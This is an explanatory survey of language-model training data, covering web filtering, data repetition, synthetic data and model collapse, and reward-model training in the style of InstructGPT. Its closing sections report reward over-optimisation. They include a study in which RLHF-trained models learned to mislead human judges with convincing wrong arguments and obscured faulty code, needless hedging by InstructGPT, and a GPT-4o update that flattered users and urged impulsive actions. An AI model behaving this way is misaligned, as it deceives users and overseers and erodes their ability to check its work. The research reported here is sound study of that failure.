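On the 670-million-token sample, they tried five filters. The loosest, the rule about common English words, kept 50.4% of the text. The full set of RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and Li's complete pipeline kept 2.1%. For the 15-million-parameter model, the first four filters still gave a lower loss than the unfiltered text after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes over the whole sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave a lower loss than all five filters after enough training. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text reached the lowest loss overall. Results on three simple benchmarks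 were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

Unfiltered text needed more passes to overtake RefinedWeb when the sample was larger, and fewer when the model was larger. At 1 billion parameters, it overtook RefinedWeb's best result after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. At 80 million parameters, unfiltered text never caught up on the 10-billion-token sample.

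Because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only about 14 million, arguably too few for any billion-parameter model to use well, Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens from Li's pipeline. The unfiltered text still won, even though the filtered side had about seven times its proportional share, so the amount of text hardly explains the result.

They then deliberately added junk, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with the words in scrambled order. Small models did worse with either kind, but the gap narrowed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding scrambled text, up to several times the amount in the original sample, eventually made the model better than training on the original sample alone. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, so a large enough model can learn something from it. The scrambled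 pages did make models worse at predicting the first word of a document, when there is no earlier text to show whether the words are in order.

False statements are a more serious danger than noise, because a model can't tell them from true ones by their form. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the error. In their analysis, a filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to four MMLU subjects and had a model classify them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, and the other three subjects were similar or better. The check was small and covered textbook subjects, where people have little reason to spread falsehoods.

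To extend the result to the full 240-trillion-token pool, Mohri and colleagues fitted the growth of the crossing point against RefinedWeb twice, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes over the pool. Both fits gave a crossing near $10^{30}$ FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than the crossing, and cite a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030.

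The agreement between the two fits is not very reassuring, because they imply very different training runs, both far outside the experiments. At $10^{30}$ FLOP, four passes over the pool would mean a model of about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter would mean about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes. At 1 billion parameters, the crossing on the largest sample took roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so the projection extends the trend more than a billionfold. It also covers only RefinedWeb's rules and leaves out the option of loosening a filter instead of dropping it. Mohri and colleagues say that filtering should still matter wherever compute is the limit.

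### Why the best cut-off changes with the size of the run

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best 10% and trains for 10 trillion tokens. The model then trains on the same 1 trillion tokens ten times, whereas without a filter it would train on every token once. The developer has to decide whether repeating good pages improves the model more than adding new but worse ones.

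The table illustrates this with made-up values. A fresh token from the top 10% counts as 1, one from the top 30% counts as 0.8 on average, and one from the whole pool counts as 0.5. The model learns 90% as much from each further pass over the same text as from the one before. The entries show how much the model learns in a run, as the equivalent in trillions of fresh tokens from the top 10%.

| Text kept from a 10-trillion-token pool | Run of 2 trillion tokens | Run of 10 trillion | Run of 100 trillion |
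|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Top 30% | 1.6 | 7.1 | 23.3 |
| Everything | 1.0 | 5.0 | 32.6 |

The strict filter gives the best results in the shortest training run, the moderate filter in the middle one, and no filter in the longest. Li and colleagues studied runs like those in the first column and Mohri and colleagues studied runs like those in the last, so their results are compatible.

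Several studies have measured the effect of real repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that repeating text helps, though according to Mohri's summary the returns diminish after around four passes. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) held the total number of training tokens fixed and reduced the amount of different text. Ordinary models with 80 million parameters did almost as well with eight passes as with one. With many more passes, the models memorised their training text and became worse at predicting anything else, a harm that the table leaves out.

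Repeating the training data began to hurt the performance of mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks and use only a few for each token, at four passes. These models normally outperform ordinary models given the same compute, but by 32 passes they performed worse. Many recent large models use this design, so they may tolerate less repetition than the older results suggest. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage, but no remedy fully matched training on fresh text.

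Jha and colleagues also tested the trade-off directly. With the same number of passes, models did better when more of their text had been through Li's filter. But one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over strictly filtered text. They expect something in between would beat both, as in the middle column of the table.

The best number of times to repeat high-quality text in training may depend more on the kind of text than on the amount. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), the best number of repetitions barely changed with the amount of unique high-quality text. That number was higher for text on which models reach a low loss, and it depended slightly on model size.

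*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) found that larger runs favour looser filters even when no text repeats. It compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and all of Nemotron-CC. Keeping 3% worked best for runs below $10^{21}$ FLOP, 10% at around $10^{22}$ and 30% beyond $10^{23}$. When models of a fixed size were trained for longer, the best filter loosened much more slowly, which suggests that model size matters more than training length.

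Mohri and colleagues offer a possible reason. A small model has to use the same parameters for good and bad text, so learning one interferes with learning the other, while a large model has enough parameters to keep them apart. They prove this for a far simpler kind of model, and the results of the junk experiments are consistent with it.

Mizrahi and colleagues summarise the trend by saying that the best share to keep grows as $C^{0.25}$, where $C$ is compute. Extrapolated from 30% at $10^{23}$ FLOP, the formula reaches 100% at about $10^{25}$, far below Mohri's $10^{30}$. But Nemotron-CC had already been filtered, so keeping all of it is very different from keeping all of Common Crawl. Patel and Han's data gains came from runs of at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, where strict selection helps most, so they could shrink at larger scale. Developers can also have a model rewrite weak pages instead of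 discarding them, which avoids part of the trade-off.

### A scaling law with a term for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to put the quality of data into the standard formula for predicting a model's loss:

$$L(N, D, Q) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $Q$ is the quality of the data, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, with 1 meaning clean text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and $B$ and $\beta$ describe how it falls as the data grows. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much quality matters. When $Q = 1$, the formula is the one from the Chinchilla study.

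The idea behind it is that poor data acts like a smaller amount of good data. The second term can be rewritten to show this:

$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} = \frac{B}{\left(D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}\right)^{\beta}}$$

A corpus of $D$ tokens with quality $Q$ is therefore worth $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$ clean tokens.

To estimate the exponents, Subramanyam and colleagues took text from C4 and damaged between 0% and 50% of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They defined $Q$ as the share of documents left intact. They then did 63 training runs with small models, each a single pass over 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens. The best fit gave $\beta \approx 0.396$ and $\gamma \approx 0.401$.

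Because $\gamma$ is well below 1, they conclude that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality does. Their formula doesn't support this for language modelling, because the exponent that matters is $\gamma/\beta$, which is about 1.01. At $Q = 0.5$, the corpus is worth about half as many clean tokens, so the models learned almost nothing from the damaged documents, which did little harm beyond using up compute. The conclusion holds for a second experiment, on English-to-German translation, where $\gamma/\beta$ is about 0.69 and a corpus with half its sentence pairs damaged is worth about 62% of a clean one.

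These experiments show that loss changes smoothly as random noise replaces good text, at least in small models that see everything once. They are much weaker evidence about filtering the web. A badly written page may hold a fact found nowhere else, while random tokens contain no information for a better model to recover. Subramanyam and colleagues used only one model size for each task, so they couldn't test whether larger models cope better with noise, which is central to Mohri's argument. They also knew $Q$ because they had damaged the data themselves, but nobody can count the damaged share of Common Crawl that way. A single number also can't describe text like Olmo 3's Reddit questions, which helped on one test and hurt on another.

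## Training on text written by models, and when it leads to collapse

Developers can stretch the supply of human text by loosening filters and repeating pages, but this adds no new text. They also train on synthetic, or model-written, text, largely because training sets have grown much faster than the web. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) puts the growth of training sets at 2.7x a year. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* (2024), Epoch AI's director put the growth of online text at about 7% a year.

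### How much human text is left

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of public human-written text is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. On current trends, the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, had already reached the same range. They used Google's index of about 250 billion pages to estimate that the searchable web holds 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of this text without making their models much worse, and that training on it repeatedly could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. This gave them about 300 trillion tokens, with an 80% chance that training runs would use them up between 2026 and 2032. The median date was 2028, or 2027 if developers train on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter to get smaller models that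 are cheaper to run.

A 2022 forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that roughly half of the good text would come from web pages and the rest from books, papers and similar sources. Counting carefully filtered web pages as good text later raised the estimate fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five.

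Both adjustments could change. The experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that very large models could learn from much of the text this estimate excludes. Those by Jha and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models tolerate less repetition than the estimate allows for. But if training sets keep growing 2.7x a year, even a stock ten times larger would last only about 2.3 years longer.

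Running out of new human-written text wouldn't stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. Paying people to write enough new text is impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing at about half that rate by early 2024. Models can easily produce enough text, but other models may not learn anything from it.

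### Model collapse in the simplest case

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known warning of collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a model on real data, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the cycle. They tested simple statistical models, image generators and language models. For the language models, they took a 125-million-parameter model called OPT and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Later generations lost the rare parts of the original data first, and then much of the remaining variety. The language models degraded much less when 10% of the original articles stayed in the training data.

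A bell curve shows the mechanism. Take 100 numbers, and fit a curve to them by computing their average and their variance (the average squared distance from that average). Draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and continue. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true centre of the curve it came from, so each fitted variance is too small by an average factor of 99/100. After $t$ rounds,

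$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

which leaves about 37% of the original variance after 100 rounds. Even that is optimistic, because a few lucky sequences stay wide and pull the average up. A typical sequence keeps only about 13%. The centre also wanders, since each sample's average is slightly off and nothing corrects the error. After 100 rounds, the centre is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from where it started.

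Rare cases disappear first. Something that occurs once in a thousand documents has a 90% chance of being missing from a sample of 100, and if it is missing, a model that learned only to reproduce that sample would never write it.

### Keeping the original data

In practice, developers keep their old web data when they collect a new crawl. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when each round's output is added to the original data and all earlier output instead of replacing them.

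In the bell-curve example, round $k$ then fits $100k$ numbers, of which 100 are new. The new numbers move the overall average $1/k$ as much as before, so the loss of variance is $1/k^2$ as large. Round $k$ therefore multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/(100k^2)$ instead of $1 - 1/100$. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, even though the original numbers make up just 1% of the data after 100 rounds.

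Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, extending earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. If each round has $T$ examples with $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so with accumulation the error stays below about 1.64 times its first-round value, no matter how many rounds follow.

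They also trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. The table compares their results for a 9-million-parameter model with the two mathematical examples. The language model's loss in the first round was 1.82.

| Training data in each round | Bell curve: variance left after 100 rounds | Regression: error after 100 rounds, relative to the first | Language model: loss in round 4 |
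|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, same amount each time | 37% | 100x | 2.39 |
| Latest model's output, more each time | 95% | 5.2x | 2.18 |
| Original data plus all output so far | 98% | 1.6x | 1.74 |

The middle row, which controls for the amount of data, shows that more text slows the decline but that keeping the original text and older output also matters. The improvement to 1.74 may come partly from training for more steps as the dataset grows. By the eighth round of replacement, a 125-million-parameter model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

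Temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, also matters. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3, the loss under replacement rose to 5.82 by the fourth round and 9.85 by the tenth. With accumulation, the fourth-round loss was only 1.75. Lowering the temperature itself removes rare wording, in addition to what sampling loses by chance.

All these models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping a fixed reference dataset, but it doesn't test whether that dataset has to be written by humans.

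### Where accumulation falls short

Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that an image generator's error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and that details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. Earlier researchers had concluded from a similar experiment that keeping the original images only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as levelling off. Even if the result is stable, too much accumulated synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

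Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit over many rounds. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues use it in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) for error that stops falling no matter how much data a developer adds. They showed that this can happen in a regression problem when just 1% of the training data is synthetic.

The two results are compatible, and the second can be less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a developer wants to estimate an average, and a share $p$ of the data comes from a model whose average is off by $\delta$. Even with unlimited data, the estimate is off by $p\delta$, so the squared error can't fall below $p^2\delta^2$. This limit is a ten-thousandth of the model's squared error when $p$ is 1%, and a quarter of it when $p$ is 50%. A small synthetic share may therefore cause an error that more data can't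 remove but that is too small to notice.

Developers could also try to prevent collapse without real data by generating ever larger datasets. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses how much data this would take, describing collapse as a progressive loss of information about the real data. In the bell-curve example, if round $k$ has $n_k$ numbers, all from the latest curve, the variance avoids shrinking to zero only if the sum of all the $1/n_k$ is finite. Steady growth, as in the middle row of the table, is just too slow, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no limit. Sample sizes would have to grow faster than that, which soon becomes expensive.

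### What selection by a grader adds

In the cases so far, each model has imitated everything the previous one wrote. If a checker discards the worst output first, the remaining text can be better than the model's average. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted solutions are correct, so the information added by the checker gives the next model better examples than its predecessor typically produces.

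*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested selection on two tasks, calculating properties of matrices and summarising news articles. Training on unselected model output made performance collapse on both. Selecting the output with a verifier prevented this, even when the verifier made mistakes. Olmo 3's programming demonstrations, which were filtered using tests, rely on the same principle.

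Selection can also speed up collapse if the grader prefers typical output. In the bell-curve example, a filter that rejects every number more than two standard deviations from the centre removes less than 5% of the numbers but 23% of the variance. After ten rounds, less than a tenth of the variance remains. A quality classifier that gives low scores to unusual writing could have a similar effect on text. A useful grader has to reject mistakes without rejecting rare but correct answers, which is much easier for arithmetic than for essays.

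### Copied, rewritten and unaided text

The information in synthetic text can come from a stronger model, from human documents, or only from the model being trained. Studies of the benefits of synthetic text often mix these cases, although each has different limits.

Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Microsoft's phi models made it prominent as a way to produce training text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1 on 6 billion tokens of filtered web text and code and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The model had just 1.3 billion parameters, but it solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, on the first attempt. Many of the training exercises also asked for short Python functions, so the score is better evidence of how efficiently well-targeted text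 teaches a skill than of general ability.

A model can outperform the model it learns from on some tasks. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that outscored GPT-4o, the main model it learned from, on science and mathematics questions. Synthetic text made up 40% of its pretraining mixture, and rewritten web text another 15%. GPT-4o wasn't the only source of information, because the mixture also contained human text and the team checked and selected some of the generated material.

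When a model rewrites a web page, the facts come mostly from the page, and the model supplies clearer wording or a different format, such as questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rewritten pages, model-written textbooks and ordinary web text in more than 1,000 training runs. Models trained on rewritten text alone learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. With plenty of training data, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

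Kang and colleagues also found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily write better training text. This makes sense if most of the information comes from the source page. Textbook-style text, where the generator has to supply the content, did worse. Training on it alone led to noticeably higher loss on many kinds of text, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The study used a little over 100 GPU-hours per model on average, so most runs were far smaller than commercial ones. Each run also involved only one round of generation, so the results don't show what happens after several.

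*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from a more varied set of rewriting methods. Models trained on its text reached the same benchmark scores up to 7.7 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text, and 2.7 times faster than models trained on the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of the *BeyondWeb* mixture beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on as many tokens of Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks and articles. The team works for DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Some of the benefit may come from the text's format resembling that of the benchmarks. The gains are also in benchmark scores, so they aren't directly comparable with Kang's gain in loss.

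These speed-ups leave out the compute used to write the text. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training on one. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore uses nearly as much compute to write a corpus as a 3-billion-parameter model uses to train on it once. If a 300-billion-parameter model were trained on the same corpus instead, writing the text would add less than 1% to the compute for one training pass.

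Model-written text is least useful for training when a model writes it for itself or a copy of itself, without a source document, a stronger teacher or a grader. Such text contains only what the model already learned, plus errors, though training on it can still help the model practise a format or use its knowledge more reliably.

### The claim that closed self-training must degenerate

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, turns this limit into a general argument against AI systems that improve themselves without end. He describes the data for the next model as a mixture

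$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

where $P$ is the real distribution of data, $Q_t$ is what the current model produces, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. If $\alpha_t$ is zero, he argues, each finite sample loses some variety and the model narrows. If $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero, the model's average output also drifts:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t + \alpha_t\,\mu_P + \xi_t$$

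Here $\mu_t$ is the model's average, $\mu_P$ is the true average and $\xi_t$ is the random error from each round of training. The outside data pulls the model's average back towards the true one, but less strongly as $\alpha_t$ falls, while the errors keep adding up. These are the same two failures as in the bell-curve example.

Zenil states that the result is conditional. If $\alpha_t$ stays above some fixed level, an idealised model with unlimited capacity converges to the real distribution instead. He defines an outside signal broadly, to include new human data, feedback from an environment, simulation results and any output that an external verifier has checked.

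Zenil's argument requires errors of roughly constant size, which is realistic only if each generation learns mainly from the latest output. Accumulation breaks this assumption. In the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error stayed bounded because older output remained in the dataset and each new batch had a smaller effect. In terms of the drift equation, the variance of $\xi_t$ shrank as $1/t^2$, so the sum of the errors had a limit. Zenil suggests that accumulation avoids collapse because the outside share stays above zero, but in these experiments no new real data arrived and the original data's share fell as $1/n$.

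Real pipelines break a more important assumption by selecting and checking output before training on it. Zenil argues that runaway self-improvement scenarios imply a vanishing outside signal because they describe systems that need less and less human input. But a compiler, a proof checker or an automated experiment can keep supplying an outside signal that corrects the model without any human involvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows verifiers and teacher models. Zenil's theorems don't cover most systems that fit this definition.

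He replies that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended work, that a learned grader can collapse along with the model, and that models exploit simple rules. These are serious practical problems, but he doesn't prove that an imperfect verifier leads to collapse, and Feng and colleagues show that it need not. The verifier has to be right often enough, and the model must not learn to exploit its mistakes. Reinforcement learning on problems that a model sets for itself can also collapse, even when a program checks the answers.

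Closed loops don't all degenerate in the same way. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) describes simple networks in which generations trained on each other's output can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset. That dataset can still contain falsehoods, and real language models are far more complicated. Zenil's argument applies best to tasks such as fiction or moral advice, where no program can check the output. If a developer stopped collecting human writing and judgements for these tasks and discarded what it had, later models would have little to correct their drift.

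## Human comparisons as a training signal, from InstructGPT to today

Stories, advice and most everyday requests have no answer key, so developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on their choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to summarising text. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people often find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, and their comparisons are more reliable than their scores.

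### The three steps of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, which came from customers using earlier versions of the model and from the contractors themselves. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations.

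The second step used comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine of the models' answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, one for each possible pair. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored the answers, with no human labelling. The team needed a reward model because reinforcement learning requires far more scores than people could supply.

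Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The full-size InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had contributed no training data had about the same preferences. Training the full-size InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

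The small model beat GPT-3 on prompts from the same service as its training prompts, partly because GPT-3 more often failed to attempt what the customer asked for. The small model wasn't more capable in general.

The choice of training tasks also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

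### Turning choices into scores

A reward model learns from choices by treating each one as evidence about a difference in score. If answers $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising a penalty of $-\ln P$ for the answer each rater chose. If the reward model scores $A$ 1 point above $B$, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chooses $A$ and 1.31 when the rater chooses $B$. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

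Raters often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two contractors gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy when trained on comparisons from those contractors, and 69.6% when trained on comparisons from others. Most training comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so the data usually didn't show whether others would have agreed.

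The reinforcement learning step maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned from demonstrations:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training averages this quantity over prompts and answers. The ideal result has a simple form:

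$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives the better of two answers only 10% of the time, and that answer's score is 1 point higher. Ideal training would raise that 10% to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. Real training only approximates these results. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in ordinary text prediction, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on some reading and translation tests.

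A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same relationship in reverse. The ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_0$ implies a score for each answer, so developers can train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes DPO as a simplification of the InstructGPT approach. The Olmo 3 team used DPO for its comparison stage.

### New ability or better use of existing ability

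In the ideal formula, an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards, however high its score. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation, which makes behaviour the model can already produce more reliable, from creation, which extends what the model can reach. InstructGPT's penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and the paper argues that training under this kind of constraint is mainly elicitation.

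The exam results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) support this view. On the multiple-choice questions in a large set of professional and academic exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before human feedback and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of the benefit of human feedback, though, because a model needs little skill at following instructions to pick a letter.

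Other measures changed much more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback and far better after it. InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers to tasks such as summarising a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Post-training also did some harm. GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before post-training, but the match was considerably worse afterwards.

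More recently, Olmo 3's score on the AIME mathematics contest rose by 4.5 points during its comparison stage. The gain on these hard problems is real, but the model may only have become more consistent at using methods it already had. To distinguish greater consistency from new ability, researchers can also count the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied to partly pretrained models, raised both the score on one attempt and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. Greater consistency alone doesn't easily explain the second gain, but this training didn't use human preferences.

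### Optimising too hard against the reward model

A reward model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well, including those the reward model overrates. Because the formula is exponential, a small error can have a large effect. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the ideal model gives that answer 2.7 times the weight it should when $\beta = 1$ and 55 times when $\beta = 0.25$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) concludes more generally that RLHF can amplify the error when the learned reward differs from true quality. Past some point, more training raises the score while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

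*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists several earlier examples. In one, researchers trained a reward model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and optimising against it produced longer but worse answers.

InstructGPT could hedge even when the answer was obvious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging as a result.

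A larger $\beta$ limits both the damage and the improvement. Developers can instead have people compare the latest model's answers, including those the old reward model overrated, and train a new reward model on these comparisons. This works only if people recognise what is wrong with the overrated answers.

### Answers that persuade people who can't check them

To test whether they do, Wen and colleagues used tasks with known answers and measured correctness separately from approval. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters, then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

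For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' comparisons of chatbots from the public site Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

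| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

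Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first case, the judges did worse than chance at choosing between the two options. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on passages, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before.

The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other, which made the error easy to spot. After training, arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the student's first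 test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled the judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The judges had only three minutes, too little for most people to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. Even before training, the judges were only a little better than chance. People with more time or expertise would presumably accept fewer errors, but raters of commercial chatbots often have little time too, and people use more capable models for tasks that are harder to check. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

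### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented failure in a commercial product involved ratings from ordinary users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

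OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

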